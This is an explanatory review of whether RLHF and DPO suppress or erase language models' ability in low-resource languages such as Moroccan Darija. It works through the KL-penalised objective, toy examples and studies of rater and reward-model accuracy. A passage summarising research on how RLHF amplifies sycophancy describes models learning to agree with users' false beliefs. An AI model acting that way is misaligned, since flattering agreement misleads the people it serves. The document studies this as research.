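# Capability loss in low-resource languages under preference-based fine-tuning such as RLHF

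## What does the claim say, and what counts as losing a language?

Large language models learn dozens of languages from raw text. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better, and some researchers suspect that this later training makes the models lose part of what they had learned in languages with little data. For example, someone in Casablanca types a question in Darija, the everyday Moroccan Arabic of about 40 million people, and the chatbot replies in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and government. The reply is fluent and may well be correct, but it is in a variety that nobody grows up speaking.

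In *Atlas-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2024) found that existing chat models asked to translate English into Darija produced standard Arabic or a mixture of the two. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) found that producing standard Arabic was the usual failure across eight dialects, including Darija. Neither finding shows whether the models never learned Darija properly or learned it before later training suppressed it. The distinction matters because more Darija text would help in the first case and different tuning in the second.

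### From raw text to rated answers

A base model is a network trained only to predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a page of homework would. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into something like an assistant by training it to imitate example answers that people have written or translated in advance. Preference-based fine-tuning usually comes next. The model, or several models, produce more than one answer to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.

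The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) still describes the same three stages of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and optimisation.

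A rater's choice is only a comparison, and training needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

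Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model is a second network that learns these scores from the raters' choices. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on every pair, minimising the average of

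$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser and $\theta$ the reward model's adjustable weights. After that the reward model stands in for the raters and scores answers that no person will ever read.

The formula doesn't account for whether the rater could read the answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference, and that the available datasets typically hold the prompt, the answers, the choice and often a timestamp. A native speaker's judgment is recorded in the same way as a guess by someone who can't read the language.

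Finally the language model trains to score well. Writing π for the model in training, the quantity it maximises is the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the model's reward for giving an answer much more probability than the answer had at the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the trade-off as improving on the learned reward without drifting too far from the reference model. In InstructGPT, the reference is the SFT model, not the base model. If SFT has already made the model slightly more likely to answer Darija questions in standard Arabic, the penalty discourages it from returning to its earlier behaviour.

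Direct preference optimization (DPO), the other main form, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that in theory it optimizes the same objective as RLHF. In practice, DPO usually uses a fixed set of texts, while RLHF is on-policy: the model trains on answers it has just produced.

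### The languages of InstructGPT

Much of this history begins with InstructGPT. A classifier labelled about 96% of its roughly 110,000 prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more. That leaves at most about 4,400 prompts, and perhaps 1,100 or fewer, for at least 20 other languages, including Spanish, French, Swahili, Malayalam and Tibetan.

About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, wrote the example answers and did the ranking. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Two contractors judging the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items beyond their expertise, but according to a footnote, some used a translation service to judge simple instructions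 in languages they did not speak. Raters can learn from a translation what an answer means, but very little about whether its grammar was right.

The resulting model followed instructions in other languages more readily than GPT-3 did, but it often answered in English. Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of this but did not report how often it happened. Researchers now call the problem language confusion. A plainer name is a wrong-language response, meaning an answer wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for.

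"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports what it calls an "alignment tax". After RLHF, scores fell below GPT-3's on two question-answering tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the RLHF stage reversed much of this loss, though translation and the two question-answering tests still lagged. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, because the reward dropped a good deal and the DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered.

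So preference tuning can make a model lose skills. But these results are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because only one of the four tests involved a second language, French, and the model had to read it but not write it.

### Low-resource at which stage?

People usually call a language low-resource when it has little raw text. But each stage of training needs its own kind of data, and a language can have plenty for one stage and almost none for the next.

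Darija is short of data at every stage of training. DarijaBERT, an earlier and much smaller model, was trained on about 100 million tokens of Darija, while Jais, an Arabic and English model, was trained on 116 billion tokens of Arabic. Darija also has no standard spelling, and people write it in both Arabic and Latin script. Shang and colleagues had too little text for a further round of text prediction, so they went straight to SFT with 458,000 examples, about 161,000 of which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated from English. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a newer family of Arabic models, presents the same collection as an answer to the scarcity of Moroccan data. Rated answers were missing altogether, and Shang and colleagues list the absence of preference tuning among their limitations.

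Bengali, by contrast, has a large press and literature, but Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, counted only 71 Bengali examples in the SFT collection for Tülu 2, an open chat model, compared with 1.15 million English ones. For the last stage, preference tuning, almost every language is short of data. Dang and colleagues call high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent in many languages". Most experiments concern languages such as Bengali and Arabic, which have a fair amount of text but few ratings, and their results may not carry over to languages with hardly any text.

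### The claim, link by link

Put as a chain, the claim about preference tuning runs like this:

1. The base model has the skill. With a suitable prompt it can write acceptable Darija.
2. The raters, or the reward model that learns from them, cannot tell correct Darija from text that merely looks plausible.
3. Their approval goes to something commoner, such as standard Arabic.
4. Training for that approval moves the model towards the commoner language.

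All four have to hold. A rater who chooses at random between two Darija answers adds noise, which doesn't consistently favor either answer, so the bias has to come from a preference for something more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides some indirect support, since it found that reward models rely on surface features such as padding and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of its evaluations. However, it did not study low-resource languages, and a preference for padding is quite different from a preference for standard Arabic.

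Three other explanations would fit the Casablanca exchange. The model may never have had the skill. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this explanation for the overuse of standard Arabic, which it attributes to a scarcity of dialect text. Or SFT may do the damage, by training the model to imitate English, translated or formal answers before raters compare any outputs. Or preference tuning may help, and the model would be worse in the language without it.

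### A gap is not a loss

A model has lost capability in Hausa if it does worse in the language than its base model did. This is different from a gap, which means that the model does worse in Hausa than in English. The two are easy to confuse because a benchmark of finished models can only show gaps.

In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 dialogues, each in both standard Arabic and the dialect of one of 13 countries, and had models pick the culturally fitting reply from three options. SILMA-9B, an Arabic model, was right 78.3% of the time in standard Arabic and 71.6% in dialect. GPT-5 did about equally well in both, at 94.3% and 94.8%. However, they did not compare any model with its own base version, so SILMA may have lost nothing in tuning despite its lower dialect score. GPT-5 may also have lost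 some ability that the three-way choice is too easy to reveal.

The gap between groups can widen while every group gains. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked for the secret word. The base model Mistral got about 8% right in all three varieties. SFT turned it into a chat model, OpenChat, and raised its accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Across all the models they tried, the disparity between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that tuning had harmed performance on Indian English, although OpenChat's score there was more than three times Mistral's.

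The same paper reports a real loss. On a Bengali question-answering test, all four finished chat models did worse than their base models, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. The smallest drop is too small to mean much, but the others are harder to dismiss.

### Erased, suppressed, or just no longer the default

An apparent loss of skill can be erasure, suppression or a changed default. Under erasure, neither prompting nor light training can bring the skill back. Under suppression, the skill is still in the model but seldom appears by default, and a few worked examples or a little training restore it. A changed default is milder. The skill is as good as ever and a plain request elicits it, but the model produces something else when the prompt doesn't specify.

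The Casablanca user could run a crude version of the test. If adding "answer in Darija" fixes the problem, the default has changed. If fixing it takes five sample exchanges, the skill was suppressed. If nothing works, tuning may have erased the skill, or the model may never have had it. The only way to find out which is to test the base model.

Training can deliberately change the language a model reasons in by default. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), SFT got a model to write out its reasoning in Greek. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accuracy, with no term to protect the language, and the measure of Greek reasoning still ended at 98.22%, slightly above where it began. This shows that reinforcement learning need not cause language loss, but it doesn't show that RLHF won't, because the run was short, trained only a small set of add-on weights, and didn't base its reward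 on anyone's preferences.

Elozeiri and colleagues tried a more invasive probe on ALLaM and Fanar, two instruction-tuned Arabic models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on dialect sentences and on the same sentences in standard Arabic, then added that difference to the activations while the model wrote, without changing its weights. The models then wrote in dialect, even when the prompt was in standard Arabic. In tests on Egyptian and Moroccan, ALLaM needed this intervention for only the first 10 to 20 tokens and then continued in dialect without it, while Fanar needed it throughout. This looks much more like suppression or a changed default than erasure. Moroccan was more sensitive to the strength of the intervention than Egyptian. As the strength increased, an automatic dialect score kept rising while the judged quality of the text fell. Elozeiri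 and colleagues did not include a base model in the comparison, so they cannot show that tuning hid the dialect.

### Why a fair before-and-after test is hard

Finding a loss requires comparing the tuned model with its base model. Because a base model doesn't follow instructions, testers put worked examples in its prompt, while a tuned model normally gets the question alone, as it would from a user. But worked examples in Darija bring back a suppressed skill. Giving them to both models makes the comparison even but may hide suppression, while giving them only to the base model may make the tuned model look worse than it is.

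The number of examples in the prompt can change a score by tens of percentage points. On a Moroccan reading test with four options per question, Shang and colleagues scored Gemma-2-9B-It, a tuned model from Google, at 31% with no examples and 69% with five. A 30-billion-parameter Jais chat model fell from 66% to 23%, which is below chance. Both changes are much larger than the Bengali losses above, even though the models' weights stayed the same. Base models also often repeat the prompt, which can be mistaken for good dialect, so Robinson and colleagues removed the copies before scoring.

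Authors also use the word "base" loosely. Dang and colleagues' "base" model, Aya 23 8B, had already been through SFT. This suits their purpose of isolating the effect of preference tuning, but the comparison cannot measure any earlier effects of SFT.

Whether a test detects a loss also depends on how it scores answers. A log-likelihood test measures the probability a model gives to each option, such as the letters A to D, without having the model write anything. A model could give the right letter the highest probability for a Darija passage and still be very bad at writing a sentence of Darija. Ryan and colleagues used both approaches on the same nine languages, among them Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. No tuned model got significantly worse in any language on a reading test scored by letter probabilities. When the models had to write out an answer after one worked example, the chat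 model Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. The tasks also differed, so scoring can't explain the whole gap, but a tester with only the letter scores would have reported no significant loss.

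## How could raters who cannot check a language push a model away from it?

The mathematics of KL-penalised training shows how votes from raters who can't read Darija could push a model away from it, even though those raters have no particular reason to dislike it.

### What the training aims at

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer *y*. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

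$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the RLHF objective from the previous section, written out as a sum over answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it in a few lines. Take −β outside the sum and write *r*/β as the logarithm of its own exponential:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

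The bottom of that fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*, fixes this:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Training can't change *Z*, which depends only on the starting model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$, which gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled by the same factor for every answer so that the total is 100%.

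β is the price of moving away from the starting model. At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Neither of the lower values is exotic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The formula itself is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

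The formula also explains why DPO has the same target as RLHF. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z* cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

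DPO adjusts the model until the right-hand side matches the raters' choices. It arrives at the same $\pi^*$ if there are enough comparisons of every kind of answer and the model is flexible enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model answers a Darija question in correct Darija 50% of the time, in standard Arabic 30% of the time, and in garbled text that an outsider would take for Darija 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the preference tuning starts from the base model, with no SFT first.

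If the raters can't read the language at all and choose at random, their preferences split 50–50 on every pair of answers. All the reward differences are then zero, so every multiplier is 1 and the shares don't change.

Now suppose the raters still can't tell correct Darija from garbled text, but they recognise standard Arabic and pick it over either alternative 73% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a one-point lead in reward, so standard Arabic gets 1 and the other two get 0. At β = 0.5, standard Arabic goes from 30 parts to 222, while Darija stays at 50 and garbled text at 20. Dividing by the new total gives the third column below.

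| Answer | Base model, or after coin-tossing raters | Taste for standard Arabic, β = 0.5 | Taste for standard Arabic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Darija | 50% | 17% | 0.008% |
| Standard Arabic | 30% | 76% | 99.99% |
| Garbled text | 20% | 7% | 0.003% |

Training settles there because the objective weighs reward against a penalty for changing the model. At β = 0.5, an unchanged model gets an average reward of 0.30 and no penalty. A model that always answers in standard Arabic gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a net score of 0.40, while the mixture in the table scores 0.54. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering in standard Arabic is only 0.12, which does very little to preserve the Darija.

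Tuning greatly amplified the raters' preference for standard Arabic. They chose Darija over standard Arabic 27% of the time, whereas the model tuned at β = 0.1 produces correct Darija about once in 13,000 answers.

### Ignorance adds noise, and a shared taste adds drift

Random votes cancel out only in large numbers. With 100 random votes between Darija and standard Arabic, the estimated reward difference would typically miss zero by about 0.2. At β = 0.1, that changes the odds between them by a factor of about 7. With 10,000 votes, the factor is about 1.2. Low-resource languages have few votes, so this noise could matter quite a lot for any one model, though it is as likely to help Darija as to hurt it.

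Averaging over many raters doesn't remove a bias they share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this by adding signatures to answers and simulating 60 annotators whose votes favored certain names. The average bias towards female names was about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, the same size as in the Darija example. Their starting model signed with a female name about half the time. After DPO, a small Qwen model put 96% of its probability on female names. The names also signaled race, and 20 of the annotators had the opposite racial bias from the other 40. DPO still raised the share for the favored race from 52% to 99%, so the dissenting minority did little to prevent the drift.

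Ferrara and colleagues also tested real annotators' preferences using MultiPref, a collection of votes from 227 people. In it, longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting won by almost exactly the same margin. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens but raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. Equally strong preferences therefore don't always change a model equally, and the 0.008% in the table is not a forecast. Ferrara and colleagues list language variety among the things raters may be biased about, but they leave testing it to future work.

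Nobody can detect the problem from the votes either. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes look the same whether an attribute is better or every annotator shares a bias towards it. Someone who saw standard Arabic win 73% of its comparisons couldn't tell from this whether the standard answers were better.

Checking whether raters agree wouldn't help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about biases that arise from shared working conditions, and the same holds for a shared taste. Two raters who choose by coin toss agree on half of their pairs. Two raters with the 73% taste agree on 61% of the pairs comparing standard Arabic with something else, so a quality check based on agreement would rate the biased raters as better than the random ones.

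Raters of low-resource languages could plausibly have such a taste. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that traces the sameness of tuned models' writing partly to people's preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias. How common the taste is among these raters is an empirical question, covered in the next section.

### The starting model matters too

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference tuning makes a trait more common. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any trait. For one that an answer either has or lacks, such as being in standard Arabic, the change in its share is

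$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *p* is the trait's share in the starting model, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with and without the trait. In the Darija example at β = 0.5, the trait's share rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92 = 0.46, from 30% to 76%.

The formula implies that tuning can amplify a habit but not create one. If the base model never used standard Arabic, *p* would be zero and there would be no drift. But a model that used it in 1% of its answers before tuning would use it in 7% after tuning at β = 0.5 and in more than 99% at β = 0.1.

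Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although they did not study the choice of language.

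A low-resource language can also stay rare when the raters are excellent. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that KL-penalised training carries over the starting model's imbalance even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose native speakers prefer Darija to standard Arabic 70% of the time, but the starting model writes 10% of its answers in Darija and the rest in standard Arabic. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the ratio of Darija to standard Arabic after tuning is 0.1 × 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.3. Darija's share rises to about 21%, roughly double where it started but far below the raters' 70%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse.

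A lower β helps in this situation because it amplifies whatever the raters prefer, good or bad. At β = 0.1, the same native speakers would push Darija to 99.8%.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses "preference collapse" differently, to describe what happens when training has no KL penalty and the highest-scoring answer takes all the probability. In the Darija example, the model would answer in standard Arabic 100% of the time.

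Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the shares of the model's answers match the raters' preferences. Their first version did badly on a small model, OPT-1.3B, which scored 2,344 on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and staying close to the starting model keeps the output readable. Their revised version worked much better by applying the new term only to answers that the starting model already finds fairly probable. In a language the starting model rarely writes, however, correct answers might well fall below that threshold.

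### Suppressed rather than erased

The ratio of correct Darija to garbled text is 5 to 2 in every column of the table. The raters couldn't tell the two apart, so both got the same reward and the same multiplier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum in general as preserving the base model while tilting it towards reward. A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too.

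In this ideal case, tuning suppresses the skill without erasing it. Of the answers not in standard Arabic, 71% are correct Darija, the same share as before tuning.

A tester might not be able to tell a rarely shown skill from an erased one. At β = 0.5, it takes about six samples on average to get a correct Darija answer. At β = 0.1, 100 samples would contain no correct answers about 99% of the time, so the skill would look erased.

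The constant ratio also makes the account testable. If garbled text makes up a larger share of a model's non-standard answers after tuning than before, a preference for standard Arabic can't be the whole explanation, and the model has probably lost some of its ability to write non-standard Arabic.

### When the reward ignores the language

A model can drift away from Darija even if nobody rates its Darija. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, regardless of language. When asked a question in Darija, the model replies in Darija 90% of the time and in English 10% of the time. Its Darija replies are correct 60% of the time and its English replies 90% of the time. English replies therefore receive a higher average reward, so the condition that Shapira and colleagues derive holds and the model shifts toward replying in English.

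With a pass-or-fail reward, however, English gains little. As β approaches zero, the optimum keeps only the right answers, in their original proportions. Of every 100 original replies, 54 are right answers in Darija and 9 are right answers in English, so the English share rises from 10% to at most 14%. A graded reward can raise it much more. If every English answer scored 0.3 points more than every Darija answer, the same average gap as with the pass-or-fail reward, English would reach 69% at β = 0.1 and keep rising as β fell.

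The 14% limit depends on the prompt. If the model never gets a particular question right in Darija, English will take nearly all the probability for that question. The limit also assumes that training reaches the ideal optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β and a model that can't represent the optimum, training may concentrate probability on fewer and fewer right answers. If those answers are in English, Darija could still disappear.

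The Greek experiment in the previous section fits this analysis. That model was already reasoning almost entirely in Greek when the accuracy reward began, so the reward had little reasoning in other languages to amplify.

### Where the formula stops applying

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with 800 pairs, each containing a raw machine translation and a human-corrected version. The pairs covered eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. Afterwards, the model still ranked many of the Italian and German pairs in the wrong order. Pokharel and colleagues also argue that the same preference gives a different training signal in languages such as Nepali, because tokenizers split their text differently from English. The speed of the drift may therefore vary by language.

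The formula also takes the reward as given, and a reward model that has seen hardly any Darija may score it almost arbitrarily. Suppose it accidentally gave garbled text half a point more than correct Darija. At β = 0.1, the ratio of correct to garbled text would fall from 5:2 to about 1:59. The earlier result about suppression therefore holds only if the reward model scores both equally. Rafailov and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a way of keeping the model where the reward model is accurate, but this can't work in a language where the reward model was never accurate.

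DPO can also make both answers in a pair less likely, because its loss depends only on the relative change in their probabilities. With β = 0.5 and pairs that only compare Darija with standard Arabic, the loss is the same whether Darija goes to 17% and standard Arabic to 76%, or Darija goes to 3.4% and standard Arabic to 15%. In the second case both have become less likely, and the other 82% can go to English or anything else that no pair covered. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the model's implied reward is also unreliable for answers that the starting model rarely gives. Correct text in a low-resource language may be among those answers.

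Finally, the derivation applies to each training prompt separately, so if all the prompts are in English, it implies nothing about Darija. The model's responses in Darija can still change, because the model uses the same weights for every language.

### Spillover from English training

Say one step of English training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. The effect on a Darija answer is approximately

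$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{Darija}}) \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{\text{Darija}})$$

where the last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. If the English step points partly the same way, Darija benefits, and if it points the opposite way, Darija suffers. The theory doesn't tell us which to expect.

A KL penalty computed on English prompts gives other languages limited protection. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. A guarantee requires measuring drift on text from the old task, which often takes too many resources or is impossible for privacy reasons. For Darija, this would mean including Darija prompts in the penalty. Computing the penalty requires no ratings, so a developer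 could do this without finding anyone to judge the answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The further the model had moved from its starting distribution on the new task, the more it had lost elsewhere. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a toy experiment where a small network learned to sort digits into odd and even and partly forgot how to recognise clothes. The researchers say they don't know why drift on one task harms another, and none of their tasks involved switching languages.

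### Why training on the model's own answers forgets less

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning forgot much less than SFT at equal performance on the new task, even with no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training. A model that learns from its own samples can only reweight answers it already gives, whereas SFT moves it towards the training examples, however far they are from those answers. For pass-or-fail rewards, they prove that under idealised conditions training ends at the perfect-scoring model closest to the starting one. In the earlier example of right and wrong answers, that is the model with 14% English.

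Models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses fixed pairs, lost about as much of their earlier abilities as models trained with SFT. DPO on fixed texts may therefore also fail to protect against this loss, though Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, so they too attribute the benefit to on-policy data. Their explanation turns on the direction of the KL divergence:

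$$\text{SFT minimises } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \text{RL minimises } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The SFT version penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to anything in the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this forces the model to spread its probability broadly, which can disrupt what it had already learned. The RL version penalises the model for producing outputs that the target doesn't contain, so training can leave old skills intact.

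Chen and colleagues illustrated this with bell curves. When the model had one curve for its old knowledge and another for the new task, training on the new task with the SFT objective reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while the RL objective left it largely intact. When the model had only a single curve, RL reduced the overlap more than SFT did, by 0.70 compared with 0.64. The advantage of RL seems to depend on the model representing the old knowledge and the new task separately.

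*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, also for bell curves. It distinguishes between an old skill's share of the output falling to zero and the skill itself changing, which is close to the difference between suppression and erasure. Training on only new data with the SFT objective drives the old skill's share to zero. The RL objective avoids this, and the damage to the old skill shrinks exponentially as the old and new curves move apart. If languages behave at all like this, training on standard Arabic should disturb Darija more than training on English does, because the two varieties of Arabic overlap much more. None of these papers tested that prediction.

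*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a very simple model with one-token answers, that SFT can cause forgetting even when the examples are flawless. SFT fits the style of the examples as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can shift decisions the model used to get right. This may be a reason to worry about translated training data, whose style is often odd even when the content is correct.

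On-policy training would not have prevented the loss of Darija in the worked example. The model already wrote standard Arabic 30% of the time, so its own samples gave the biased reward standard Arabic to reinforce. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues used rewards for task success rather than human preferences, so they did not test this problem.

On-policy training does avoid making the model imitate text it would never have written. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) rely on this for Norwegian Bokmål in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They first trained their model on 1,000 English examples, in a single pass so that it wouldn't lose its Norwegian. They then trained it on its own Norwegian answers, scored by a judge that doesn't write fluent Norwegian. By the covariance argument, this should preserve fluency as long as the judge's scores are unrelated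 to fluency. If the judge gives stilted Norwegian higher scores, the model's stilted answers will become more common.

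## How well do raters and reward models judge low-resource languages?

The Norwegian method works only if the judge's scores are unrelated to fluency. The claim about preference tuning requires a worse judge, one that can't tell correct text from plausible text in a low-resource language (the second link) and that favors something more common (the third). Researchers have tested both links, mostly on reward models and on language models prompted to score answers, and much less often on people.

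### The people who rate

Developers publish little about which languages their raters can read. Ouyang and colleagues at least gave some of their contractors' nationalities and mentioned the translation service. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found limited documentation of who annotates most reward datasets. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 207 studies of language-model safety and says that safety work in other languages tends to rely on smaller pools of raters. Projects for Basque and Icelandic have managed to recruit native raters.

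There is a little evidence on how often native speakers agree with preference labels made in English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English set of better and worse answers and asked native speakers to pick the better one in a sample of pairs. Their choices matched the English label 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the team filtered the data and discussed disagreements with the annotators, but those later judgments were no longer independent. Most disagreements were about safety, with annotators picking a helpful but harmful answer over the refusal labelled as better. That probably explains why Spanish, the best-resourced of the three languages, started lowest, and it makes the figures weak evidence of how well anyone can judge the language.

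Translation can change how an answer reads to a rater. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studies how models respond to users' factual errors, a lead annotator labelled answers from English machine translations, and two native speakers per language checked the labels against the originals and sometimes changed them. Both German annotators refused to count words such as *praxisnah* ("practical") as praise, although the English version had read like a compliment. These labels aren't preference ratings, and German is not a low-resource language. But if translation from German can add a compliment, a rater who reads Bodo answers only in translation could easily reward a tone that the original doesn't have.

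### Accuracy from Portuguese to Bodo

Each item in a reward benchmark is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as better. A reward model gets the item right if it scores that answer higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

M-RewardBench covers 23 languages besides English. Gureja and colleagues translated the English prompts with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and dropped the bad ones. They then tested about two dozen models. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for prompted judges and more than 8% for trained reward models and models tuned with DPO, with the worst falling over 13%. Averaged over all models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The better judges' accuracy varied much less across languages. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82% in Persian and 85% in French, while Tülu 2 13B, an open model tuned with DPO, scored 58%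 in Persian and 74% in German.

*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, a Skywork reward model and a Qwen judge, beat the original results on this benchmark. But *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge answers about images, notes that none of the 23 languages counts as low-resource, so it adds Bengali and Kazakh.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 judges and reward models in 18 languages, including low-resource languages such as Swahili, Basque and Galician. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 18.4% lower than in English on safety and 12.8% lower on questions about rhyme, spelling order and words that sound alike. Accuracy on mathematics was higher than in English, which Son and colleagues think is because the model that wrote the wrong solutions made more obvious mistakes in low-resource languages. They could not compare accuracy on ordinary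 chat because their source of human rankings had fewer than 40 usable examples for each low-resource language.

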